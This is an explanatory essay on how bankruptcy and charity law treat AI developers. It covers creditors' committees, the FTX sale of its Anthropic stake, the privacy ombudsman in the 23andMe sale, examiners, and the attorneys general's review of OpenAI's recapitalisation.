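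That representative would still not cover everyone a model might harm. In the Grossman's case of 2010, the same appeals court ruled that a claim arises when a person is exposed to the product or conduct that later injures them. Someone who used a chatbot before the bankruptcy and whose illness appears afterwards fits that description. Someone attacked three years after the sale by a criminal who used the model to plan the attack probably does not, because nothing had happened to them when the company went bankrupt. They may be able to sue the buyer, but nobody would represent them when the estate chooses a buyer.

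### A worked example

Suppose that an AI developer causes a serious accident and files for bankruptcy, and a buyer pays $6 billion for everything it owns. The developer owes $2 billion to secured lenders, $1.8 billion to suppliers and $20 billion to injured people. The secured lenders are paid in full, and the bankruptcy case costs $0.2 billion. That leaves $3.8 billion for the $21.8 billion of unsecured debts to suppliers and injured people, or about 17 cents for each dollar owed.

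Suppose the committee suspects that the company paid its owners too much before it failed. If an investigation and lawsuit cost $50 million and recover $1 billion, the pot grows by $950 million and the payout rises to about 22 cents on the dollar. At those amounts, the work is worth paying for if it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of success. The lenders get their full $2 billion with or without the lawsuit, so delay can only hurt them, which helps to explain why they ask for tight budgets.

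| Case | Left for unsecured creditors | Paid per dollar owed | Suppliers get | People already injured get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $6 billion | $3.80 billion | 17.4 cents | $0.31 billion | $3.49 billion |
| Same sale, with a $50 million investigation that recovers $1 billion | $4.75 billion | 21.8 cents | $0.39 billion | $4.36 billion |
| Sale at $7 billion, no investigation | $4.80 billion | 22.0 cents | $0.40 billion | $4.40 billion |
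| Sale at $6 billion, with $10 billion of later injuries sharing equally | $3.80 billion | 11.9 cents | $0.22 billion | $2.39 billion |

A higher price also increases what claimants recover. Each extra $1 billion adds 1 ÷ 21.8, or about 4.6 cents per dollar claimed. Suppose a developer with strong security and a record of careful testing bids $6 billion for the model weights, while a company that plans to strip out the safeguards bids $7 billion. A person with a $1 million injury claim would get about $174,000 if the first bidder won and $220,000 if the second did. Committee members have a duty to all the creditors they represent, so even a member who feared the second buyer would find it hard to give up $1 billion of other people's money to stop that sale.

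The committee would have reason to support the lower bid if the higher one might fall through. Judges approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer, and they consider how certain a sale is to close. If a regulator could block the $7 billion sale and the weights would then sell for only $4 billion, creditors would do better on average with the careful bidder's $6 billion once the chance of a block exceeds one in three. A regulator can therefore bring creditors' interests closer to the public's by saying early which buyers it would oppose.

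The last row of the table shows how the interests of present and future victims conflict. If $10 billion in claims for later injuries shared equally in the fund, everyone with a claim today would lose nearly a third of their payout.

### FTX and its Anthropic shares

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with an $8 billion shortfall in customer funds. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had put $500 million into Anthropic, and by early 2024 the stake was about 7.8 per cent of the company. The administrators who had taken over FTX wanted to sell it to help repay customers. Some customers objected, but FTX reached a compromise with them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and the judge then approved the sale and let FTX decide when to sell.

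In the first round, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for two-thirds of the stake (The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*). An Abu Dhabi investment company bought $500 million worth, the trading firm Jane Street $100 million and funds managed by Fidelity $50 million. FTX sold the rest about two months later for $452 million, with the venture capital firm G Squared as the largest buyer (crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*). The two rounds raised about $1.3 billion, roughly a sixth of the shortfall in the accounts.

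At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, the same stake would have been worth about $37 billion, 28 times as much (Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*). Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, has criticised the administrators over the sale (Grigera Naón 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*).

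Criticism of the sale of FTX's Anthropic stake relies on hindsight and overlooks how little creditors can gain from waiting. They can collect what the company owes them and, at best, interest. If Anthropic had stumbled, FTX's customers would have borne the loss, and if it did well, most of the gain beyond their claims would have gone to others. The plan that a judge approved in October 2024 promised most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, with interest. A committee acting for people in that position should usually prefer a certain sum now. This limit on their gains also makes creditors poor guardians of a developer's long-term prospects, because they want to leave once they are paid.

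Safety and security affected the sale only through Anthropic's restriction on buyers. Its founders could reject buyers but took no part in raising the money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors, and its executives cited national security (The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* (2024), citing CNBC). The restriction did not extend to Abu Dhabi. FTX was selling a minority stake in a company that was still in business and could reject buyers. If the developer itself is bankrupt and its model weights are for sale, there is no separate, healthy company to do so.

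### What an AI developer's estate contains

An AI developer in bankruptcy may have no model weights. Builder.ai, a British start-up once valued at about $1.5 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025 after creditors seized most of the cash in its accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). It had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300 per cent, and programmers allegedly did by hand much of what it attributed to AI. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, concludes from the case that bankruptcy lawyers need engineers to help them check whether the technology is real and whether the company owns it.

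Builder.ai's creditors had no official committee to hire those engineers, because official committees belong to Chapter 11 and the company filed under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the remaining assets and distributes the proceeds. When a Chapter 11 case becomes a Chapter 7 case, the committee dissolves and the trustee takes over the company's legal position, not the committee's, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Creditors in Chapter 7 can elect a committee to question the trustee, but it has no general right to advisers at the estate's expense. Builder.ai's lenders had also taken most of the cash before the case began, leaving little to pay advisers.

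Even when the technology is real, the estate gets only the rights the company had. A company that has adapted another firm's model may own its adjustments but not the underlying model. A company that uses a model through a paid API has only a contract, which it may be unable to transfer. Chafetz and colleagues cover both cases but not companies that train and run their own models, for which the law is least settled.

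An AI developer may have trained its model on news archives, academic databases or other material under licence. Many licences restrict transfer, and some allow the owner of the data to cancel when the licensee goes bankrupt, although bankruptcy law limits such clauses. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the American law firm Spencer Fane, discusses whether the weights remain lawful to use if the licence ends, which no court has decided. The weights might be a derivative work that depends on the licence, or so transformed that they have become a separate asset.

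If the developer copied material without permission, even a sale free and clear of other people's claims probably can't protect the buyer from liability for running the model afterwards, according to Spencer Fane, because that is the buyer's own act. Bidders will lower their offers to allow for the risk, so creditors will recover less. In the worked example, a discount of $1 billion costs creditors 4.6 cents on the dollar, and a data owner who demands $500 million for its consent costs them 2.3 cents.

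It is also unclear which property right protects weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, and training is largely automatic, so copyright protection may be weak. Trade secrets count as intellectual property in bankruptcy, as Morgan Lewis notes, but only while they stay secret. A committee that wants more bidders will want more people to examine the model, and each of them adds to the risk that the weights leak. A leak would ruin the price and put the model in unknown hands, so on this point creditors and the public share an interest in keeping the weights secret.

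Spencer Fane describes a market in which AI developers buy the internal messages, code reviews and customer-service logs of failed companies as training data. Employees wrote much of this material without expecting outsiders to read it, but that alone gives them no claim on the estate, and a committee has a strong incentive to support a sale.

The same lawyers think contracts for computing power and server space may be a close second in value. A developer that reserved scarce chips at an old price holds a contract that rivals would pay for. Bankruptcy law generally lets a company transfer a useful contract even if its terms forbid this, provided that the new party covers any missed payments and can be expected to perform. Non-exclusive licences are often an exception, so a contract that combines servers with licensed software may or may not qualify.

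### Do committees raise recoveries?

The best evidence on committee members concerns hedge funds. *Hedge Funds and Chapter 11* (Wei Jiang, Kai Li and Wei Wang, 2012) examined 474 bankruptcies that began between 1996 and 2007. Hedge funds took part in most of them, sometimes as members of the official committee. Where they were involved, especially as unsecured creditors, companies were more likely to emerge from bankruptcy and junior creditors recovered more. Managers were also more likely to lose their exclusive right to propose a plan.

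This study supports the idea that experienced, well-funded creditors can stand up to managers and secured lenders. It is weaker evidence that committees themselves help creditors. Hedge funds choose which bankruptcies to enter, and although the study tries to correct for this, some of the effect may come from good choices. A family suing over a chatbot has neither a fund's money nor its experience. Simply comparing cases with and without committees would not show whether committees help either, because creditors volunteer to serve when there is money to win, so recoveries might be higher in those cases whatever the committee did.

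Capture is harder to measure because committees deliberate in private. In the asbestos case, Truck alleged that the companies and the claimants' representatives had colluded at its expense, but the Supreme Court decided only that Truck was entitled to make that argument. Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of the payout, so they have a strong reason to increase it and little reason to hold out for terms that bring in no money, such as a promise from the buyer to keep a model's safeguards.

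A large AI developer's committee would face a further conflict, because the developer's biggest unsecured creditor might be a supplier of computing power. If a bankrupt developer abandons a long-term computing contract, the supplier gets an unsecured claim for its loss. Adding a $30 billion claim to the worked example cuts the payout at a price of $6 billion from 17.4 cents on the dollar to 7.3. The supplier would hold 58 per cent of the unsecured debt and be the first candidate for a committee seat.

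Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power and build AI models, so this creditor could also be a rival, a shareholder or a bidder for the weights. It might favour a buyer who would keep renting its servers over one who would pay more. A committee can exclude a member from discussions in which it has a conflict of interest, and other creditors can ask the judge to remove that member. The injured people's share of the debt would have dropped from 92 per cent to 39, which would give them a good reason to ask for their own committee.

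## Ombudsmen and examiners who investigate for a court

A US bankruptcy judge can get a report from a neutral investigator, whereas a creditors' committee argues for the people it represents and usually keeps what it learns confidential. A consumer privacy ombudsman advises on a sale of customers' personal data. An examiner investigates the company itself, often because someone suspects fraud or mismanagement. The US Trustee chooses both the ombudsman and the examiner, and the bankruptcy estate pays them.

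Suppose selling a chatbot's conversation logs to an advertising company would add $10 million to the price. The lawyer for the creditors' committee should support the sale because creditors would get more. An ombudsman should tell the judge how much privacy users would lose, and can recommend conditions even if they would lower the price. Neither an ombudsman nor an examiner can veto a sale.

### When a sale needs a privacy ombudsman

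Congress created the ombudsman in 2005, largely because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000. Toysmart had promised never to share the names, addresses and children's birthdays it collected, but then tried to sell them to the highest bidder. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued, then settled on condition that the buyer be in the same line of business and follow Toysmart's privacy policy, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review.

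Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal information if a company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, bars it from transferring that information to outsiders. The company can sell the information if the sale is consistent with the policy, for instance because the policy makes an exception for a sale of the whole business. Otherwise, the company can sell it only after the US Trustee appoints an ombudsman and the judge considers the circumstances and finds "that no showing was made" that the sale would break other laws. This wording puts the burden on objectors to show that the sale would be illegal, and an ombudsman's doubts alone do not meet it.

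Section 332 requires the ombudsman to be appointed at least seven days before the sale hearing. The ombudsman can tell the judge what the privacy policy allows, what privacy customers would gain or lose, and how to reduce any losses. The judge can adopt the ombudsman's suggestions as conditions of the sale or ignore them. The ombudsman's fees, like a committee's, come out of money that would otherwise go to creditors.

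A judge can also order the appointment of an ombudsman when the law does not require one. When the cryptocurrency lender Celsius planned to sell the financial data of about 600,000 customers, it argued that its policy allowed the sale. The judge wanted a neutral adviser anyway because of the amount of data. In an 86-page report, the ombudsman explained the specific risks to Celsius customers, some of whom had already suffered a leak, and suggested leaving certain inactive accounts out of the sale.

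Many ombudsmen's reports are less useful. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* relies heavily on the legal scholar Christopher Bradley, who found that about 33 people had served as ombudsmen and that seven of them had handled about two-thirds of the cases. The ombudsmen copied much of their text from earlier reports or quoted it from privacy policies. In the carmaker Chrysler's 42-day bankruptcy in 2009, the ombudsman mostly recommended the Toysmart conditions, then reused parts of the report for General Motors about a month later.

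Getting an ombudsman appointed can be hard too. Would-be ombudsmen cannot request their own appointment, few customers have enough at stake to request one, and creditors would rather save the money and time. Some companies hire their own privacy expert or add protective terms before anyone objects, then argue that the case does not need an ombudsman.

### Who would investigate 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe, which analysed customers' saliva samples and reported on their ancestry and health risks, tried to choose its own investigator. In 2023 hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers, and the resulting lawsuits were perhaps the company's biggest financial burden when it filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025.

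23andMe asked the judge, Brian Walsh, to rule that it did not need an ombudsman. According to *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale of the business. Walsh refused, and on April 7 the company instead proposed a "customer data representative" who would review its security, advise on bidders and file a report that balanced customers' interests against getting a high price for creditors (Bauer 2025, in *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*).

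Texas and the US Trustee each asked for an ombudsman within three days. Texas argued that the company had amended its policy 22 times and that nobody could be sure which version bound which customer. The US Trustee objected that the company wanted to choose its own watchdog and narrow that person's role. As a fallback, the US Trustee suggested an examiner to investigate the privacy issues.

More than 25 states also opposed the company's plan, arguing that 23andMe wanted someone who would "tell this court everything is fine" (Knauth, *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy*). On April 29 the parties agreed to an ombudsman with an initial budget of $300,000. The US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

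### What the ombudsman recommended

Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on June 11, when two bidders were still competing. He gave great weight to what ordinary customers would have understood. 23andMe's privacy statement did not include the word "bankruptcy" until June 2022, and millions of customers had not logged in since. For most of them, the company's frequent public promises about privacy were far easier to see than a clause about changes of ownership (The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*). Richards could not conclude that the sale was consistent with the company's policies or would comply with state genetic privacy laws.

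He wanted the company to get separate consent from every customer before transferring their data. If the judge would not require that, he proposed letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until each customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify every customer of the sale and of their right to delete their data.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* criticises the report for starting with a conclusion and then looking for facts to support it. It argues that Richards did not explain why a sale in bankruptcy was worse for customers than an ordinary merger, which 23andMe could have agreed to a year earlier without any ombudsman. This is a good point about consistency, but it could equally support asking for consent in mergers, since customers have much the same reason to worry about a stranger getting their DNA data whether or not the seller is bankrupt.

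### Why the judge approved the sale

Seven bidders took part in an auction that opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a new non-profit funded by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, was the backup bidder at $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not raise its bid in a final round on June 13.

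More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to 23andMe's sale to TTAM, mostly over privacy, but only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still actively opposed it at the end of the hearing. Laws in those five states require a genetic testing company to get a customer's separate consent before transferring the customer's genetic data to others. 23andMe planned to move its assets into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. TTAM would then own the company that held the customers' data, without buying the data directly.

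Walsh approved the sale on June 27. He first rejected the company's argument that it could ignore state limits on selling personal data as long as its privacy policy allowed a sale. He pointed out that this argument would let a bankrupt video service sell its subscribers' viewing histories even where state law forbade it. This part of the ruling helps users because it means bankruptcy does not generally override state privacy law.

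But he also found that the sale did not break the five states' laws. He thought that legislators could not have meant to require consent every time a company moved data to its own subsidiary to keep the business going. Those laws also did not regulate who could buy the subsidiary's shares. Texas law gives people a property right in their DNA samples and test results, but Walsh held that they exercise it by acting, for example by deleting an account, and that the company need not treat silence as a refusal. He accepted that the states' complaint that the deal put form over substance was not preposterous. In July a lawyer for California made that complaint more bluntly: "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025)).

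Walsh still had to decide whether to impose Richards's consent requirement as a condition of his own. He declined for three reasons:

1. Customers would deal with the same business, employees and privacy policy as before, under a familiar founder, so the effect on their privacy was too small to justify a court stepping in.
2. The sale might collapse. The purchase agreement assumed that no court would seriously restrict the use of the data, and Wojcicki testified that customers in California and Texas alone were worth about three years of growth.
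3. The parties could avoid the requirement by issuing new shares to TTAM under a reorganisation plan. The data would never leave the company, so no consent law would apply. 23andMe estimated that this would cost at least $20 million, and the buyer's extra privacy promises would not apply.

The first reason depends on the buyer, and would have been much weaker if Regeneron had won, since the data would have gone to a drug company with other businesses. The second encourages buyers to threaten to leave, although here the company's losses made the threat believable. The third would apply to many other companies. If a buyer can buy a company's shares without asking customers, a judge who requires their consent to an asset sale may only make the deal slower and more expensive.

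Customers also had money at stake, because the main creditors were people affected by the data breach. Apart from some insurance, the sale was their only obvious source of payment, so a consent requirement that protected their data could have reduced their compensation.

### What customers got

| Richards's recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Consent from each customer before the data moves | Refused |
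| Consent before the buyer uses the data | Refused |
| Notice of the sale and of the right to delete data | The company sent notices from June 11 and agreed to send another before closing |
| A binding duty on the buyer not to act against customers' best interests | Refused, because no one would be in a position to interpret and enforce it |
| Special protection for the data of customers who have died | Walsh recommended it to the buyer but did not require it |

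TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and customers' right to delete their data permanently. It also promised to obey privacy laws from which non-profits might be exempt, to accept limits on reselling the business, and not to share personal information with insurers. It would set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days of closing and give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.

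It is hard to tell how much of this Richards achieved. Walsh noted that some of Richards's recommendations no longer mattered because TTAM had agreed to certain terms. State attorneys general also claim credit for privacy protections, and Delaware withdrew its objection after TTAM made concessions (CoastTV's *23andMe settlement provides millions after 2023 genetic data breach*). The states could delay the closing by going to court, while Richards could only give advice. Still, he gave the objectors a detailed, independent analysis for a small part of the cost of the case, with an initial budget of about 0.1 per cent of the sale price.

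About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, protected themselves by deleting their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing. The day before Richards filed his report, the company told Congress that nearly 2 million people had asked to delete their data, so the report can't have caused most of the deletions, and publicity probably had more effect. Deletion did not help people who had died, lost their passwords or ignored the emails, and some customers told Richards that they had struggled to delete their accounts.

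The US Trustee's insistence on independence led to a dispute about Richards's lawyers. He wanted to hire WilmerHale, a law firm that had worked for a would-be buyer of 23andMe's assets. The US Trustee objected on July 10 that this was a conflict of interest, which the firm disputed (Law360's *The People of the State of California v. 23andMe Holding Co*). Walsh allowed the appointment on July 22 (Geoghegan (2025), in *WilmerHale Can Advise 23andMe Ch. 11 Data Ombudsman*). By then the report was six weeks old and the sale had closed. An ombudsman with a tight deadline needs lawyers who know both privacy law and bankruptcy, and firms with that experience often also work for buyers and sellers.

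### California's appeal

Rule 2018(b) of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure lets a state attorney general speak for consumer creditors if the judge finds it in the public interest, but bars the attorney general from appealing. For this reason, Walsh doubted that the states could appeal his ruling, but he left the question to a higher court. He also shortened the pause before the sale could close from the usual 14 days to 10, because the company was losing money every day.

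California asked for a longer pause. By the state's count, Californians accounted for about 1.8 million of the company's roughly 10 million genetic profiles. Walsh refused and thought the appeal was likely to fail. A federal district judge, Matthew Schelp, paused the sale for a few days but then found no sign that Walsh had abused his discretion (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025)). The federal appeals court for the region refused an emergency request, the pause expired on July 12, 2025, and the sale closed.

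In August, California dropped its challenge over the pause but kept its main appeal, asking Schelp's court to undo the sale. On September 29, 2026, more than a year after the closing, the court ruled that the state lacked standing and upheld the finding that TTAM had bought in good faith (Atkins 2026, *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge*). The good-faith finding alone would have made the sale very hard to reverse.

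On October 19 California agreed to drop any further appeal and settle its claims over the data breach for $6 million, though the settlement still needed court approval (Knauth, in *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for $6 million*). The other states could receive up to $18 million for their claims over the breach, and affected customers receive $46.75 million through a class action.

So no appeals court has decided whether a state can appeal a sale of this kind. A state could argue that Rule 2018(b) restricts it only when it speaks for consumer creditors, not when it enforces its own privacy law. Until a higher court agrees, a state that wants to stop a sale should ask the bankruptcy judge for the conditions it needs and, if it loses, seek a stay immediately. Who owns genetic data is also unsettled. A group of states sued separately over this but dropped the case on July 30, 2025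 (Mealey's, *After 23andMe's Bankruptcy Sale, States Drop Suit Over Genetic Data Ownership* (2025)).

### Examiners and the FTX ruling

Appointing the examiner that the US Trustee had suggested for 23andMe would not have depended on the wording of a privacy policy. Section 1104(c) of the Bankruptcy Code lets creditors, shareholders, other parties in interest or the US Trustee ask for an examiner in a Chapter 11 case at any time before the judge confirms a plan. Examiners can investigate fraud, incompetence, misconduct and mismanagement by past or present managers. They must file a report, which is normally public, so creditors, journalists and regulators can read it.

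The judge must order an examination on request if the company owes more than $5 million in fixed, unsecured debts, not counting debts for goods, services or taxes, or debts to insiders such as directors. Below that threshold, the judge may order one if it would benefit creditors, shareholders and the estate.

For years judges disagreed about whether "must" was mandatory. The FTX bankruptcy settled the question for Delaware. The US Trustee asked for an examiner in December 2022. FTX's new managers and its creditors' committee objected because the managers were already investigating the collapse and creditors would have to pay for a second inquiry. The judge agreed, fearing that an examiner would cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $100 million.

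In January 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware reversed his decision. It held that the law required him to appoint an examiner once the debts passed $5 million, as FTX's had, and that he could decide only the scope, length and cost of the examination. The court also said FTX needed an examiner because Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm handling the bankruptcy, had advised FTX before it failed, so the company's inquiry might have to examine its own lawyers. It added that an outside report would let the judge consider the wider public interest before approving a plan.

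With the judge's approval, the US Trustee then appointed Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor, to review the existing investigations and Sullivan & Cromwell's possible conflicts before doing any new work. The inquiry cost a small fraction of the $100 million the judge had feared. Cleary reported in May 2024, about two months after his appointment. He found no evidence that the firm had known of the fraud or ignored warning signs, though he recommended a closer look at its advice on some earlier transactions. He also reported that FTX had paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers before its collapse.

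FTX's case supports having examiners because Cleary's findings carried more weight than the same conclusions would have coming from Sullivan & Cromwell, not because he uncovered a scandal at the law firm. After the ruling, the creditors' committee also has one less way to save money, since it can no longer persuade a Delaware judge to do without an examiner once someone entitled to one has asked.

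### How far this covers an AI developer

The ombudsman's remit covers personally identifiable information that people give a company to get a product for personal, family or household use. This includes names, email addresses and other information that would identify someone if disclosed. Chat logs tied to a consumer's account would probably qualify. Logs that the company has made truly anonymous would not, and a business customer's records probably would not, even if they contain its employees' private messages.

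Model weights do not normally meet the definition of personally identifiable information. A model can reproduce some of the personal information in its training data, so an ombudsman could argue that selling the weights means selling that information. No court is known to have accepted this argument, and it would not address the main safety worry, that a buyer might remove the model's safeguards or fail to prevent its theft. Promises about safety testing are not personal information. An ombudsman could still mention them, but section 363(b)(1) would not require the judge to consider them.

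Lawyers already expect disputes about consumer privacy when AI suppliers go bankrupt (Law360, *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt*, 2026). The clearest example since 2025 is Character.AI, where the judge has ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. Walsh's first reason for refusing to require consent is weaker there, because the app's buyer is a new company and most of the employees have gone to Disney, so users can't expect the same people to look after their conversations. His concern about scaring off the buyer is just as strong, because Character.AI is also losing money quickly.

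Other recent cases did not meet the requirements for an ombudsman or examiner. iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, filed for Chapter 11 in December 2025 with a plan that gave all its shares to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. Roombas can map the inside of people's homes, but the customer data would stay in the same company under a new owner, so the deal did not require an ombudsman. 23andMe had kept this kind of deal as a fallback. iRobot's largest debts were a secured loan and manufacturing bills, which do not count towards the $5 million threshold for an examiner. Builder.ai went into Chapter 7, which does not provide for examiners.

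An examiner could do more about safety than an ombudsman. In the Celsius case, an examiner compared what the company had told customers about its business with how it operated, and found large differences. An examiner could check an AI developer's published safety tests, incident reports and security claims in the same way. Examiners mainly investigate the bankrupt company, though, and the public would also want to know what the buyer plans to do with the model. In the 23andMe case, the US Trustee asked for an examiner to report on the proposed sale, so a judge might be willing to include the buyer's plans in an examiner's investigation.

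A young AI developer could owe billions of dollars and still fall below the $5 million threshold. Its biggest bills are often for computing power, which is a service, and claims from people injured by its chatbot have no fixed amount until a court or a settlement decides them. A developer that had sold bonds or borrowed without security from outside investors would easily exceed the threshold.

Anyone who wants an examiner would also have to ask early. Cleary needed about two months, and Character.AI expects to close its sale 80 days after filing for bankruptcy. A request after the auction would probably come too late to affect who gets the model.

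## Attorneys general as representatives of the public

Ombudsmen and examiners are appointed only once a company is bankrupt. If a charity owns or controls an AI developer, the attorney general, a state's chief law officer, represents the public while the company is still solvent by enforcing the charity's purposes. The biggest test of that power on an AI developer so far is OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025.

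### Why a state officer speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

A charity has no shareholders who could replace its directors. The people it is meant to help usually can't sue either, because courts don't give standing to everyone who might one day benefit from, say, a medical research fund. If nobody else could enforce the charity's purpose, its directors could sell its assets cheaply to their friends without being challenged in court. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for enforcing charities' purposes centuries ago, and American states kept the arrangement.

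OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents "all of humanity" in her dealings with the company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has a say, because the company is based in San Francisco and California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

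In California, a charity must normally give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it parts with all or substantially all of its assets. The attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses, and can ask a court to stop a deal, remove directors or make them repay what the charity lost. But the attorney general can't run the charity. Courts usually respect decisions that directors make in good faith, so the state has to prove a breach of duty or a departure from the charity's purpose, not just a bad decision.

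Attorneys general also have interests of their own. Most are elected by the voters of a single state. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and California wants AI companies' jobs and taxes. A user in Brazil is part of "all of humanity" but has no vote in either state.

### Blue Cross of California and the hospital rules

In the 1990s many American non-profit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit companies or were sold to one. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in 1993 sold about a fifth of it on the stock market. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, because its parent company was still a non-profit, and so owed the public nothing. Consumer groups and legislators disagreed. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, pressed Blue Cross to give up the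 value of the business. By 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, were due to receive cash and shares worth about $3 billion.

The public gave up control of Blue Cross in exchange for money. That is reasonable for a health insurer, because a foundation with $3 billion can pay for clinics without running an insurance company. It is worse for a charity that exists to keep a dangerous technology safe, because a foundation that has sold its control can fund safety research but can't stop a release.

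Under a 1996 California law, a non-profit that wants to sell a hospital to a for-profit buyer needs the attorney general's written consent. The attorney general considers whether the price is fair, whether insiders profit, where the money will go and how the sale will affect local health care. The attorney general must decide within 90 days, with one possible extension of 45 days, and must first hold at least one public meeting in the hospital's county, so patients and nurses can speak without hiring a lawyer. The state can also hire its own experts and charge the cost to the selling non-profit.

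The attorney general can attach conditions to the consent, and these can end a deal. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved the sale of six hospitals run by the Daughters of Charity to Prime Healthcare, but required it to keep most services open for ten years. Prime withdrew, and the hospitals, which were losing money, had to look for another buyer. The conditions therefore had a downside for the patients they were meant to protect.

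No similar statute covers AI developers. When OpenAI decided to restructure, Bonta and Jennings had only the general law of charities to work with.

### OpenAI's two plans

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit managed it. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. In October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company, Delaware Attorney General Jennings wrote to its lawyers asking to review the terms before any deal closed (Axios, *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024).

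OpenAI announced its plan that December. A PBC would run the business, and the non-profit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan resembled the Blue Cross settlement in giving the non-profit shares in place of control. Meta urged Bonta to stop the conversion, according to The Markup (2025), and so did campaign groups and Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI. Former employees objected that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for failing its public mission, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Under the December plan, only shareholders could have sued to enforce that mission.

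OpenAI dropped this plan in May 2025 and announced that the non-profit would stay in control. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) attributes the change to discussions with the two attorneys general and with non-profit groups. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) also credited civic leaders and both offices, and accused Musk and other critics of spreading "a false narrative" for their own profit. These influences cannot be separated, but the attorneys general had the most leverage. Both could sue without having to argue about standing. SoftBank, OpenAI's biggest new investor, had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if the company did not restructure by the end of the year, so even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win would have been expensive.

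Jennings's office then looked for an investment bank to value OpenAI's assets independently, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). She hired Moelis & Company and outside lawyers, but did not disclose who paid them when she announced the result of her review. Who paid matters because an office without a budget for bankers has to accept the company's own numbers.

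The two attorneys general also used the review to raise product safety. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a Californian teenager after long conversations with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They told the company that its charitable mission obliged it to make its products safe. A regulator reviewing an ordinary merger could not easily have made that argument.

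OpenAI's recapitalisation closed on October 28, 2025. California Attorney General Bonta's office had investigated for a year and a half by then, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners and former staff, had opposed the deal, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

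| | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the PBC's directors | Non-profit has only a minority shareholder's say | Non-profit alone appoints them |
| Safety decisions | At best, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Attorneys general | No power over the PBC through charity law | Can hold the non-profit to its duties and OpenAI to its commitments |
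| Non-profit's stake | Reportedly $30 billion, about 9 to 19 per cent | $130 billion, or 26 per cent, plus a warrant |
| Profits above the old caps | Lost | Lost |

Some of the increase in the stake's value came from OpenAI's rising valuation. A 26 per cent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion. At that price, the share that OpenAI was reportedly considering in January would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion, so the 26 per cent stake was worth at least $35 billion more to the non-profit. The warrant gives the non-profit more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

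What the non-profit lost is harder to value. OpenAI has not published the details of the profit caps or the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders can't work out whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the non-profit for rapid growth when caution would serve the public better.

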